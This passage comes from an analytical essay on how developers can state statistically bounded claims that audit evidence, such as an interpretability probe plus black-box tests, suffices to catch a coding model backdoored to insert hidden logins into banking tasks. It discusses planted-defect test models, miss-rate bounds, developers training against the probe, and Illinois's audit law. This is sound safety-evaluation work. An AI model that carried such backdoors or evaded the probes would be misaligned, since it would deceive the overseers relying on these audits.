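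A decision curve always includes the two policies that need no test, because a test is worth using only if it beats both. At a cost ratio of 30, the black-box tests do slightly worse than holding every model. When the normal policy is to intervene for everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend converting net benefit into interventions avoided. In their hypothetical example, using a prediction model at a switching belief of 10% is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Compared with holding every model, using the probe at a cost ratio of 10 is equivalent to releasing 81 more sound models per 100 without releasing a defective one.

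The curve should cover only switching beliefs that someone could reasonably have. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for prostate biopsies because they think nobody should require a higher risk of cancer before accepting one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recommends net benefit over a score that averages across all switching beliefs, but *A Consequentialist Critique* accepts averaging if it covers only the relevant interval. For the bank, that interval is 3.2% to 16.7%.

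Two technical mistakes could distort the curve for an audit tool. One is to take the share of defective models from the test set, which is 37.5% here because the developer chose to include 60 defective models and 100 sound ones. Using that share would make the probe's advantage over the black-box tests appear to be 0.11 instead of 0.03. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses the same problem in medical studies where researchers choose how many healthy people to include for each patient.

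The other mistake is to trust an auditor's probabilities because they rank models correctly. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a clinical model's predicted risks by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and refuses a biopsy. An auditor with the same fault would lead the developer to release a model that had a 40% chance of a defect. A developer that collects probabilities instead of verdicts, so that it can apply any cost ratio later, must first check them against the true states.

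Decision curve analysis can also include the burden of the test. Researchers ask how many people they would put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. A developer reluctant to give outsiders access to its weights might accept 50 perfect audits to find one defect, a burden of 1/50, or 0.02. This would reduce the probe's advantage from 0.03 to 0.01. The cost of staff time is usually a fixed sum, so the developer should divide it by the cost ratio before subtracting it from the net benefit.

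Confidence intervals matter less for choosing a method than many researchers assume. Vickers and colleagues give the example of someone in a hurry choosing between a bus route that averages 30 minutes and one that averages 35. The faster route is the better choice even if the difference isn't statistically significant, and a developer can choose between the probe and the descriptions in the same way. But a claim of sufficiency asks other people to rely on the result, and the developer has an interest in making it. Those people can reasonably ask how bad the error rates could be, given the data.

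### How many test models it takes

The probe helped the auditor catch all 60 defective models, but its true miss rate may not be zero. If the miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching n independent defective models in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. Showing at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% therefore requires at least 59 defective models with no misses, so the developer's 60 are just enough.

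The same standard applied to the 10 false alarms among 100 sound models gives an upper limit of 16.4%. If both rates are at their limits, the expected loss is

loss = 0.164 × (1 − π) + 0.05 × π × r

for a prior π and cost ratio r. With a prior of 10%, this is 0.17 at a ratio of 5, 0.20 at a ratio of 10 and 0.30 at a ratio of 30. The developer can therefore claim that the evidence is sufficient within 0.30, although its best estimate of the loss is 0.09. The confidence that both limits hold at once is at least 90%.

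A good method can easily fail this test, since one with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 models. A developer who wants to allow for one miss needs 93 defective models, and one who wants to show a miss rate below 1% needs 299 with no misses. The developer must fix the number in advance. The calculation isn't valid if the developer can add models until the result looks good, or drop a missed model as a faulty example. The test also can't include models used to adjust the probe's settings.

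The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but AuditBench's 56 flawed models are versions of only 14 planted behaviours, with four models for each. A method will probably detect flattery in all four versions or in none. If the four versions always gave the same result, a perfect score on all 56 models would show only what a perfect score on 14 would, that the miss rate is below 19%. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would be worth about 22 independent ones, and the limit would be about 13%. Auditing each model 16 times gives a better estimate of how much the auditor's results vary, but it doesn't add new behaviours.

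For the bank, 60 independent models would need separately chosen triggers and training data, and preferably different training methods and starting models. The sound models need variety too, since 100 snapshots from a single training run might all pass for the same reason. At 3,000 tasks per model, engineers would have to review 300,000 tasks to confirm that 100 models were sound. Many developers would probably presume that most of the models they label sound are sound without checking, and they should state this in the claim.

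### Where the claim is most likely to fail

These calculations use models in which the developer planted flaws, so they provide no direct evidence about flaws that arise by accident. One remedy is to store the weights of released models and run the method on them when a flaw is discovered. But the flaws that are discovered are likely to be the conspicuous ones, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

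Another remedy is to compare two methods. Suppose one finds 20 real flaws in a collection of models, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first method found two thirds of the flaws that the second found. If it finds the same share of all flaws, there are 30 in total, and the two methods together have missed five. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both methods to find, which seems likely for two methods that read the same activations. Checks that work differently, such as the altered prompts Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, should be less likely to miss the same flaws, but they can only confirm flaws that someone has already found.

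Even if planted and natural defects are equally conspicuous, a method may have learned to detect something that only happens to accompany the planted ones. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training examples contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for these examples could represent either doctors or men. Similarly, if one team built all the defective test models with the same training recipe, a probe might detect the recipe rather than the defect. Lee and colleagues also cite a real failure, in which an SAE feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

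A developer can test for this by building the probe on some training methods and defects and testing it on others. It can also calculate how often the probe could fail before the claim no longer held. If a tenth of real defects are unlike those in the test models and the probe misses them all, the miss rate could be as high as 14.5%. The loss would still be within 0.30 at a cost ratio of 10, but would reach 0.58 at a ratio of 30.

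Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, and a claim with a stated miss rate can meet that standard. For example, if an auditor's stated miss rate were 5% and it missed five of 20 new defective models built by outsiders, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a 5% miss rate would produce five or more misses only 0.3% of the time.

Defects outside the listed states are harder to handle. The bank's model might leak customers' data without ever adding a hidden login, or add one only after a phrase that no task in the collection contains. The developer can add a state for "some other serious defect" and give it a prior, but has no test models for estimating a detection rate. The prior alone may then determine the decision. At a cost ratio of 30, the head of deployment should hold any model with more than a 3.2% chance of a serious defect. If other defects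 are just as harmful and have a 4% chance of being present, even a perfect test for hidden logins can't justify a release. Evidence can therefore be sufficient to rule out the named defect but not to release the model.

People may also disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. The developer loses revenue when it holds back a sound model, while the bank's customers bear much of the loss from a defective one. Guo and colleagues point out that even one doctor may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Each party can use its own ratio if the developer publishes its error rates and their limits. A regulator who thinks the right ratio is 50 can put it into the formula and find a possible loss of 0.40, which is outside the claim. If the parties can't agree on any range, they could instead use the informativeness gap that Feng and colleagues propose,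 though few audits will have enough test models to estimate it precisely.

Finally, a claim goes out of date. Further training can change how a model represents a defect, and the developer may train against the probe, deliberately or not. A new version of the AI auditor may interpret the same evidence differently. The baseline can change too. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, as Lindsey fears, black-box tests that worked on last year's model may miss more defects in this year's, and so may audits that combine those tests with the probe.

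A developer can't repeat the whole study after every change, but a small test would reveal a large rise in the miss rate. If the rate had risen to 50%, the chance of catching ten new defective models in a row would be about 0.1%. Catching all ten would show only that the miss rate is below 26%, which is not enough to renew the claim.

### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers starting in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside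 auditor every year.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The Act does not require the auditor to determine whether any model has a defect. It sets no miss rate, cost ratio or tolerated loss, so a developer could follow its own framework, receive a good report, and still release a defective model.

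A claim of sufficiency would not satisfy this duty, since it leaves out most of what the auditor has to examine, but it could serve as evidence. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess them. A developer could promise in its framework to release a model only with a current claim of sufficiency for each listed danger. The auditor could then check whether the claims existed, whether the tests took place as described, and whether any claim had expired. This would turn part of a technical question into one about compliance, which is what auditors must judge under the Act.

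The range of costs would have to be wider than the bank's. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If holding back a sound model costs $10 million, $1 billion in damage gives a cost ratio of 100. At that ratio, the developer's 60 defective models would only support a limit of 0.65 on the loss. With 299 defective models and no misses, the limit would be about 0.25.

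Some of the Act's other rules would help make such claims credible. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break that rule if it called its evidence sufficient without saying that the evidence was sufficient only at low cost ratios.

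The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Since the audit concerns compliance, these might not include the weights and test models needed to repeat the developer's experiments. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

An annual audit is too infrequent to keep a claim current. A claim could instead expire whenever the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer must already publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments for each such deployment, and its framework must explain what counts as a substantial modification.

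### A model statement

For the bank's coding model, the developer could make this statement:

> The head of deployment will decide whether to release this version of the coding model to the bank or hold it back. Our black-box tests and probe together are sufficient for this decision within 0.30, where holding back a sound model counts as a loss of 1. This means that knowing for certain whether the model is defective, which here means that it adds a hidden login to at least one in 1,000 banking tasks, would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.30. The claim holds if releasing a defective model is 5 to 30 times as bad as holding back a sound one, and if the prior probability that this model is defective is at most 10%. The auditor is the AI agent named in our test report, working with two security engineers and the budget stated there. In our tests, this auditor flagged all 60 defective models,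 which we built independently of one another, and 10 of 100 sound ones. We had not used any of these models to develop the probe. At 95% confidence for each rate, the auditor misses fewer than 5% of defective models and flags fewer than 16.4% of sound ones. We assume that hidden logins in this model are no harder to detect than those in the test models. The claim does not cover other defects, or triggers absent from our collection of tasks, and a release also requires separate evidence about those. The claim expires after six months, or as soon as we change the model's weights, the auditor or the probe, use the probe in training, or learn of a hidden login that the auditor missed.
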